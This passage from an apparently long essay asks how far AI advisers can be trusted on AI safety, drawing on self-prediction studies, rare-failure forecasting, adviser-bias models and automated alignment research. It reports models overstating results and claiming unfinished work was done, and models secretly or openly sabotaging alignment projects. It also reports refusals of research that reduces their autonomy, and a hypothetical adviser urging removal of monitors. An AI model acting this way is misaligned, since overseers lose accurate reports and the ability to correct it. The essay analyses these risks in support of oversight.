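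A warning system may not need these results to count as introspection. But all these experiments test whether a model notices a foreign pattern that somebody has just inserted. A tendency to cheat comes from training and is part of the network's ordinary operation, so there may be nothing unusual for the model to notice.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that the wider evidence on privileged access is also mixed. For example, when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

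### What models say they would do, and what they do

The most direct test of self-prediction for safety purposes is *Strangers to Themselves*, by Blandfort and Pawar (2026). They used nine existing tests, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and blackmail, to measure how often 12 models from six developers misbehaved under various conditions. They also asked each model to predict its own rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the prediction is no guide to which conditions are worse.

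When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well, at 0.28. Averaging how other models had behaved gave a correlation of 0.53.

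| Test | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average measured behaviour of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects the model gets wrong | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Giving up correct answers under pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail and similar scenarios | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average of all nine tests | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

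In the table, the models being questioned had seen the exact test questions or, for longer tasks, the opening of the scenario.

The first row concerns whether models know which tasks they will fail. They know to some extent, but mostly by knowing what language models in general find hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation on this test is specific to the individual model, so special access can add hardly anything. Earlier research on single factual questions was slightly more favorable. Binder and colleagues cite a 2022 study of models of roughly GPT-3's ability, which found mixed but generally positive evidence that a model predicts its own knowledge better than another model can.

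The blackmail scenarios are the closest to what a worried developer would ask about. The best method for these was to run the model on newly written scenarios of the same type and count what it did, which gave a correlation of 0.56. This method did poorly on most of the other tests, averaging 0.14, so one good result is only weak evidence for it. Still, a developer who can stage the situation should do that before relying on the model's own prediction.

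Naming the model as the subject consistently made the answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. When asked how often it would drop a correct answer if the user pushed back, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject. A model's statement that it would never blackmail anyone is therefore poor reassurance, and a developer would get a less biased answer by asking what a capable AI agent would do.

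Blandfort and Pawar also ran a test close to the one in the formula above, checking whether a model's report improves a prediction that already uses other models' behaviour. Reports based on a description made no detectable improvement. Reports based on the exact questions helped a little, with a correlation of 0.12 after allowing for the other models. Even this could come from reading the questions carefully, which any good forecaster could do.

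These results conflict less with Binder's than they seem to. Binder's models predicted one short answer, which a model may be able to compute when asked. A model doesn't compute its rate of misbehaviour across hundreds of situations at any single moment. Similarly, people know what they are about to say but often misjudge how frequently they interrupt.

Some of the study's most advanced models hardly ever misbehaved in the longer tasks, which left little to predict, and they may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Advanced models were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

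Another approach, which OpenAI tried in 2025, is to train models to confess misconduct. A confession describes something the model has already done, so it helps predict the next failure only if somebody uses it to make a forecast. The model that confessed probably shouldn't make that forecast. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a separate model given the same record. If confessions are honest, their main value may be as data for an outside analyst.

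### Measuring rare failures from outside

The advice argument can still hold, because a board or developer needs a good forecast of what a model will do, whether it comes from that model or from another one with better data. The harder problem is getting the data. A safety test may cover a thousand prompts, while a popular system handles billions of requests a day, so a failure that happens once in a million requests will probably not appear in the test.

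*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that haven't yet happened in testing. It relies on the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A prompt that gets a safe reply once may still have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of getting a dangerous one, and researchers can often measure that chance without waiting for the dangerous reply.

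1. Define the behaviour, and collect $m$ test prompts of the kind that users will send.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability $p$ of the behaviour, either by generating many replies or by reading the probability of a particular reply directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The slope $a$ is negative because high scores are rare.
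5. Extend the line to the $n$ prompts expected in real use. The worst of them should score about as high as one prompt in $n$ does, so set $S=1/n$ and solve:

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_{\text{worst}}(n)\approx e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities, such as the worst flood in a century. The extremes of very different distributions tend to follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

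Suppose, for illustration, that the worst prompt in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about $10^{-2.7}$ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1.8}$ for the worst in 100,000. So even if nothing went wrong in the test, the method predicts that at least one prompt in 100,000 will produce the behaviour nearly 2% of the time it is sent.

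The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

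They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of standing instructions, for example to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions for which a developer would need a forecast, those where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not.

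An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 50 can be good enough when the true probability could lie anywhere between one in ten and one in a billion. The method also avoids part of the problem with judging forecasts of rare events, because researchers can check its forecasts thousands of times on each model.

The method has three important limits. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, which is far less than forecasting across billions of requests would require. They also assumed that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, although attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. If a model would copy itself to an outside server only when it found a real opportunity, and no test prompt looks like one, the ten highest scores won't show the danger. Finally, somebody has to define a behaviour before the method can forecast it.

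### Successor models and interacting systems

In Krueger's example, an AI tells its owner that it can build a successor with a 90% chance of being aligned. The AI can't get that number by examining itself, however well it can do so, because the successor doesn't exist yet. It would have to estimate the number from how earlier successors turned out, and another AI with the same records could do that too.

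Even modest changes to a model can make its predictions about itself out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour to teach them to predict it. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their earlier versions. Binder and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o, whose behaviour they changed by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. However, GPT-4o made these predictions after the change. Before a developer trains a successor, the best available evidence is probably the measured behaviour of similar models, which was also the best guide on average in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

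Other failures arise from the way many AI systems interact. Suppose that a hundred investment funds each use an AI agent that sells once prices have fallen by 5%, and that each fund's sale pushes the price down by another 0.2 percentage points. Every agent can describe its own rule and predict exactly when it will sell. But a 5% dip will trigger all hundred sales and become a 25% crash. The size of the crash depends on how many funds use the same rule, and no agent can discover that by examining itself.

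Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Errors tolerable in one system can compound across a network. Agents competing on their owners' behalf may collude, and agents that serve their owners faithfully may still conflict because their owners want different things.

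The people and institutions around a model can also fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates misaligned AI from harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive pressure, and points out that misuse may begin with a system that works as intended. The analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities, but the distinction matters for gradual disempowerment. A tax ministry's AI might correctly predict that it will assess every return honestly for the next ten years. Over the same period, the government could come to depend less on its workers, a change that would show up in the public accounts even if the model made no errors.

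An adviser could still foresee such failures if it had information about the whole system. In the funds example, it would need to know all hundred selling rules, which the funds have good commercial reasons to keep secret. Hammond and colleagues recommend simulating large groups of interacting agents and studying how well the simulations match real deployments.

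## When can an AI's advice about itself be trusted?

Simulations of many interacting agents produce more material than people can read, so another AI system will often interpret them. If that system is misaligned, its summary may leave out what readers most need to know. Relying on an AI's advice about misalignment is therefore circular, because the advice matters most when the adviser itself may be misaligned. If the adviser says that all is well, readers can't tell from this whether it is aligned, because a misaligned system could say the same thing.

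Much advice doesn't have this problem. A finance ministry can ask an AI what would happen to tax revenue if wages fell by half, and the AI may have no stake in the answer. Greenblatt's argument about gradual disempowerment also assumes that developers have already solved single-single alignment, and so that the AI advisers are honest. But someone has to judge whether developers have solved it, and they will be tempted to ask the models.

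### How much is a reassurance worth?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system it plans to release is dangerous, and asks an AI adviser. The adviser is honest but fallible. It warns in 90% of dangerous cases and in 10% of safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the developer's new odds:

$$\frac{P(D\mid r)}{P(\text{not }D\mid r)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(r\mid D)}{P(r\mid \text{not }D)},$$

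where $D$ is the danger and $r$ is the adviser's report. The developer starts at odds of 1 to 4. A warning is nine times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one, so it raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. A reassurance is nine times as likely in a safe case, so it lowers the odds to 1 to 36, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that half of all advisers always reassure, and the developer can't tell which kind it has. The developer then hears a reassurance in 55% of dangerous cases, because the honest half still miss one danger in ten. It hears one in 95% of safe cases. A reassurance therefore lowers the estimated probability of danger only to 12.6%. A warning still raises the estimate as much as before, because only honest advisers give one.

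The developer learns even less if the danger is the adviser's own misalignment. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the adviser is misaligned, that a misaligned adviser always reassures, and that an aligned one reassures 90% of the time and otherwise raises a false alarm. A reassurance then raises the probability of misalignment to about 22%, because a misaligned adviser is slightly more likely to give one. A warning would be false and would prove that the adviser was aligned, because only aligned advisers give warnings in this example.

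A misaligned adviser might also give false warnings. It could call a monitoring tool unsafe so that its developer removes the tool, or call a rival model unsafe so that its own successor is chosen instead. If half of advisers are honest and the other half toss a coin to decide whether to warn, a warning raises the estimated probability of danger to only 37%.

| Adviser | Danger after a warning | Danger after a reassurance |
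|---|---|---|
| Honest but fallible | 69% | 2.7% |
| Half always reassure | 69% | 12.6% |
| Half warn at random | 37% | 9.7% |
| The danger is the adviser's own misalignment, which it always denies | 0% | 22% |

The last row assumes that a misaligned adviser never admits anything. If it admits its misalignment with probability $c$, then after a reassurance

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{reassurance})=\frac{0.2(1-c)}{0.2(1-c)+0.8\times 0.9}.$$

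When $c$ is 10%, the same as an aligned adviser's rate of false alarms, the answer stays at 20% and the developer has learned nothing. When $c$ is 50%, it falls to 12%. So whether it's worth asking an AI about its own alignment depends on how often misaligned systems admit that they are misaligned, which researchers can at least try to measure.

### Advisers who lean a little

An adviser that always lies is an extreme case. A more ordinary one shares most of its client's aims but is slightly biased, perhaps because the firm that trained it makes money when clients go ahead. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that an adviser can send without expense or penalty and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a biased adviser can communicate under these conditions. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by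 changing its behaviour, the adviser reports only which part of a range the truth lies in. These parts become fewer and coarser as the adviser's interests move further from the client's.

Suppose a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the adviser knows its level. A board wants its precautions to match the danger, but the adviser wants them 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the precautions and its ideal. The adviser can't credibly report the exact figure. If the board believed the report, the adviser would subtract 10 points. If the board then added 10 points back, the adviser would subtract 20, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

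The most informative arrangement that gives the adviser no reason to lie has two messages, "below 70" and "above 70". The board sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for the first message and 85 for the second. If the danger is exactly 70, the adviser would like precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Below 70 it prefers the first message and above 70 the second. The advice reduces the board's typical error (the root mean square) from 29 points to 18.

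In general, if the adviser's lean is a fraction $b$ of the whole range, the largest possible number of messages is the largest whole number $N$ for which

$$2N(N-1)\,b<1.$$

There can be seven messages with a lean of one point in 100, but a lean of 25 points or more leaves only one, so the advice carries no information.

In the two-message case, everything the adviser says is true, yet the board can't tell a trivial danger from one of 69. Asking for a more precise answer wouldn't help. Today's language models may not calculate as this adviser does, and their clients rarely know the direction or size of their bias. But the same reasoning shows why checkable claims help. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end, an adviser can withhold information but can't lie, because the client can verify whatever it discloses. An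 adviser with good news then has a strong incentive to prove it, so the client can treat silence as bad news. A developer can move its adviser towards that end by demanding logs and repeatable tests.

### Flattery

Many AI systems tend to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) describes as servile or insincere flattery, especially to gain favour. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

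AI systems seem prone to sycophancy when they give advice. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems giving advice about personal relationships endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Users can't count on more capable models to be franker, since Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper which found that training language models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

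A chief executive who has spent a year preparing to hand the firm to an AI system will probably show their commitment to the plan when asking whether it is safe. A sycophantic AI adviser will reassure enthusiasts and warn sceptics, so the people most likely to go ahead are the least likely to hear an objection. They may also keep returning to it for advice. Cheng's team concluded in a March 2026 *Science* paper, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), that sycophantic AI promotes dependence.

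Batzner and colleagues point out that researchers have not tested whether people themselves perceive these answers as flattering. Flattery is easier to work around than deliberate lying, because it depends on the adviser knowing what the client wants, and the client can often hide that. The chief executive can present the charter as a competitor's proposal, or ask one copy of the model to attack it and another to defend it.

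### Poor work on safety questions

An adviser can also mislead by presenting bad work as good. Greenblatt, who had expected powerful people to ask AIs for advice, criticized the available models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), drawing mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He reports that the models oversold their results and played down problems. On large tasks, they often skipped the harder parts and then said they had finished. They did this most on tasks that were hard to check, and advice about the long-run future of a company or a state is among the hardest work to check.

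Greenblatt mainly blames this behavior on training that rewards a model for appearing to succeed when graders can't easily tell whether it has. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a hidden plan. He also used them unusually, running them for long periods on very difficult projects. Even so, he would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest.

More encouragingly, he also found that when he asked a model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. So the admission rate $c$ seems to be high for this small kind of misconduct, provided that somebody asks. A client who only reads the final report would never find out that the work was incomplete. And a model that admits to skipping a step might not admit to something that would lead its developer to retrain it.

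*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models deliberately underperform on safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had four models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Tasks included generating training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some cases the models were supposedly changing themselves. Each task gave them ways to underperform. An AI grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people who reviewed a subset of those runs found only false alarms.

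Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. A refusal is inconvenient, but the developer knows about it and can give the job to someone else.

Later experiments did find covert interference. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave each of 12 models a simulated alignment project that it had already objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or blocked the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time.

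The researchers searched for a situation that would produce such behaviour and adjusted it mainly against two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results show that covert interference can happen, but they can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The samples are also small. A model that secretly interferes 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no interference in 20 runs.

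Most models in these tests either did the work or openly objected. That is better than the adviser in the table that always reassures, but it doesn't justify accepting a report unchecked. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists dishonesty among the problems researchers haven't fully solved.

### Can people check the answers?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that clients who don't know what to ask an AI can't fix this by asking it for the right questions. He gives several reasons, any one of which he thinks would be enough. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, and nobody thinks to ask whether the design would make it easy to build a bomb. If the AI suggested that question and answered no, people who knew too little to think of the question probably couldn't judge the AI's reasons for its answer either.

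They may trust the answer anyway. Wentworth compares this to Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of noticing a newspaper's mistakes on a subject you know well and then believing its next article on a subject you don't. Training adds to the difficulty because developers can only reward what they can measure, so they reward questions and answers that look good to raters. People normally improve a process by noticing and correcting mistakes, but acting on malicious advice even once could do permanent damage.

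In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth illustrates the client's position with a comic sketch in which a customer orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the customer understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects this kind of ignorance to be the main obstacle when people ask AI for work they couldn't do themselves, and he thinks making the expert more honest would do little about it. He recommends that clients learn more about the subject, and thinks even partial knowledge would help.

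The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than coming up with it. Managers hire lawyers and engineers whose work they couldn't do themselves, and are often right to be satisfied. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay added that if checking were no easier, someone who solved alignment could hardly convince anybody of it, and markets in ideas wouldn't work. In his *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proofs, and he expects it to help with more conceptual work.

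How well this reply works depends on what the adviser says. Warnings are easier to check than reassurances, at least when people can demonstrate the danger on a small scale. An adviser that warns that a monitoring tool misses a certain kind of cheating can supply an example, and an engineer can run the tool on it that afternoon. No single example can establish that the tool has no serious gaps. A forecast that a charter will leave shareholders powerless in fifteen years is hard to confirm or refute. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the faults he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but very likely that similar ones would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

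### Asking several systems

A developer can also consult rival firms' AI systems and check whether they agree. In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth ridicules a version of this idea. He says that using one AI to police another is like asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Even if the mayor can't find a flaw in the plan, the mayor should expect it to destroy the city. A commenter replied that weaker groups routinely do better when stronger ones compete for their approval, as shoppers do with firms and voters do with political parties. Shoppers and voters can choose between competitors, but another commenter doubted that humanity would keep that ability with AI systems.

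Several advisers help only if they don't all fail in the same way. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincide. Their tentative analysis of seven alignment techniques found many shared weaknesses.

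The effect on advice is just as large. Suppose that, in the earlier case where half of advisers always reassure, a developer consults five that make their mistakes independently. If each adviser separately has a 50% chance of being honest, five reassurances lower the probability of danger from 20% to 1.6%. But if all five learned from similar data and similar ratings, so that either all are honest or all always reassure, the probability is still 13.6%, which is higher than after a single reassurance. Five honest advisers would raise at least one false alarm in 41% of safe cases, so unanimous reassurance is evidence that the advisers always reassure.

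Greenblatt's experience suggests that AI reviewers share weaknesses with the systems they review. A separate copy of the model caught many problems in straightforward cases. On harder projects, the reviewer sometimes read a write-up and wrongly concluded that a model had achieved something, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the model cheated could also look better than honest ones. Reviewers from another developer should be harder to mislead if they work from the raw logs without the first model's account.

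### Building a record

Clients often trust human advisers because of their past performance, and they could do the same with AI, but a record is evidence of honesty only if it includes cases in which the adviser had something to hide and somebody else knew the truth. An excellent record on petrol prices mostly shows that an adviser is good at forecasting, because it had no reason to lie about them.

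Researchers could create such cases by training models to have known faults and then asking the models about them. Suppose they questioned 50 faulty models and all 50 admitted the fault. If such models concealed their faults more than 6% of the time, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 50 admitting them. With a concealment rate of 6%, an adviser's reassurance about its own alignment would lower the estimated danger from 20% to 1.6%. Before the test, the same reassurance would have given no reason to lower the estimate.

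That figure assumes that faults that arise by accident in training behave like ones researchers planted. An accidental fault might be harder for the model to describe, or more likely to come with a reason to hide it. Models can also behave differently when they believe they are being tested. And a record goes out of date when the developer trains a new version, which now happens every few months for the leading models.

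No track record removes Wentworth's worry about a single irreversible mistake. The reviewer of his essay thought that outsourcing might still work for people who took one step at a time, reflected for a long time on each proposal and had strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A developer can take one step at a time by trying a recommendation on one team's programming agents before applying it to the whole company, but it can't test a decision to publish a model's weights this way, because nobody can recall the copies.

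## What if no remedy is known, or it arrives too late?

An honest AI adviser with an excellent record may still know of no fix for a problem it predicts. Suppose it tells a developer that a new training method will probably produce a model that hides its mistakes, and that it knows no way to prevent this. The developer can decide not to use the method, so one of the six conditions, that a mitigation exists, may still hold.

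People can slow, pause or decide not to build a dangerous system without any scientific discovery, and they have this option for most dangers that nobody has created yet. So when an AI can foresee a danger but can't fix it, people mostly have to decide who will bear the losses from going without the system.

### The cost of restraint

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion and be worth another $0.5 billion to customers, but would have a 10% chance of doing $20 billion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage is $2 billion and the total benefit is $1.5 billion, so society would be better off without the release. But if courts could make the developer pay at most $3 billion, its expected payment would be only $0.3 billion, and releasing the model would gain it $0.7 billion on average. An AI adviser could explain this to the board, which would still have a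 financial reason to release the model. That reason would disappear only if the developer stood to pay at least $10 billion.

Restraint can also harm other people. If the model would speed up cancer research, a two-year pause could mean that some patients die who would otherwise have lived, and patients may reasonably respond to the same forecast differently from healthy people. So restraint can do more harm than it prevents. Its main advantage is that people can usually reverse it, since a developer that waits a year can still release the model.

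Restraint does nothing about a model whose weights are already public, and it achieves little if a rival builds the same system anyway. Restraint is also hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, because there may be no single dangerous system to leave unbuilt. Thousands of employers would have to refrain from replacing people with AI, even though each replacement looks harmless on its own.

People lose something every month that a pause lasts. Unless they are willing to give up the system for good, someone has to find a remedy during that time.

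### Can AI find the missing remedy?

AI systems have had the most success with failures that people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model.

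Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score, and posted the result where the other agents could build on it.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

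$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{score before}}.$$

A model that goes from 40% to 55% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such figures, which means multiplying them together and taking the root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on another, the ordinary average is one third but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

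For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that nobody had mentioned to the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When another AI probed the trained models in open-ended conversations, they nearly always behaved better than the originals.

Chen and his co-authors also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

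Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Such luck can't explain the gains on the hidden benchmark, since nobody used that benchmark to pick the top-scoring methods. So the gains from the remedies are probably real, but the size of the agents' lead over human researchers is uncertain.

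A developer facing a new danger may have no benchmark to give the agents. Even with a benchmark, the experiments may be slow. If a failure appeared only after an AI had spent five days on a task, 150 trials would take about two years if run one at a time, or five months if run five at a time. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to test for, because nobody has a half-hour test of whether a constitution will keep people in control for thirty years.

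### Open questions and untested ideas

Agents did much worse when they had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, which was also Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves and wrote a paper on each question. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' versions as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

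One agent had to find a way to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it was designed for. It tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent finished with 59% of its budget unspent. The other agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected both agents' drafts for many of the reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

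An AI that reports knowing no remedy may just have given up early, and a developer that trusts the report could abandon a useful system unnecessarily. Before accepting such a report, the developer should ask what the AI tried, how much data it used, and what it would do with another month.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

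Remedies can also look better in a proposal than they turn out to be. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each received a randomly assigned research idea, written by a human expert or an AI, and spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out. Other experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the finished projects. The table compares their scores with the scores the same ideas had received as proposals.

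| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, this difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now far behind the best, and it could not test them. The agents in Chen's study, by contrast, could drop an idea half an hour after it failed. Si and colleagues' results are therefore a stronger reason to distrust untested remedies than to doubt that today's AI could find good ones.

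For now, people seem most useful before AI agents start work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how humans direct AI agents to create benchmarks and found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Someone has to notice a new danger and work out how to measure it before agents can search quickly and cheaply for a fix.

### Remedies that only seem to work

A developer can hold back if it knows it has no remedy, but it will go ahead if it wrongly believes it has one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider this mistaken belief a serious danger of handing alignment research to AI, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything.

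They give several reasons why people might miss an AI's errors more often than a human's. Training an AI to win reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the ones left are mainly those they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent that writes a test for whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py". The model could read the name, realise it was being tested and behave well.

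The number of proposals adds to the problem. Suppose agents propose 1,000 remedies, of which 20 work. The developer's tests accept all 20, but also accept 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 20 of the 69 accepted remedies, or 29%, work. More proposals of the same quality would give the developer more good remedies, but wouldn't make it easier to tell which ones they are.

Bowkis and colleagues share Wentworth's worry about irreversible mistakes, because developers might discover such a mistake only after releasing a misaligned AI. This worry applies most to research without a clear measure of success. Chen's team chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, and they caution that their results may not extend to research that is harder to check.

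### When the remedy needs a more capable AI

One way the plan could fail, according to Barnett, is that only a superintelligence could find the remedy. Suppose AI becomes able to solve a problem at capability level $r$, and the danger begins at level $d$. If $r$ is lower than $d$, a developer can stop between the two levels and consult the AI for as long as it likes. If $r$ is higher, the developer creates the danger before it can get the advice.

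A common plan for avoiding this is to make AI more capable in small steps, with each generation helping to align the next. Chen and his co-authors tried one such step by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

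This suggests that an AI can help align a slightly more capable one, at least against failures that people can measure. However, the test was fairly easy, because the early version had already received some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that produced the final figure. Repeating the process over many generations would also require each step to be very reliable. If each generation has a 98% chance of being aligned given that the last one was, the chance that the twentieth is aligned is about 67%.

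Treating capability as a single scale may also be too pessimistic. An AI could be excellent at tax law or mathematical proof and useless at breaking into computers. If so, developers might be able to build an adviser that isn't itself dangerous, provided they work on the right abilities first.

### The case for leaving problems to later AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects the argument that we should do very little now except alignment research. According to that argument, a misaligned superintelligence would take over regardless of our other preparations, and people could ask an aligned one to solve everything else. The paper does accept part of this. For example, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today may find that AI soon "swamps" those efforts.

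Their own figures show how strong the argument for waiting could be. They estimate that, if current trends continue, AI research will grow at least 25-fold each year once it matches the amount done by humans. At that rate, it would be 625 times as large after two years, and AI would do the equivalent of a year of all human research in about 14 hours. A think tank that had spent those two years on a report about taxing robots might have done better to wait.

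Chen's study offers some small-scale support for this. The researchers compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference. But all the agents had read the same survey of earlier human research, so the result shows only that one more human idea didn't help.

### The case against waiting

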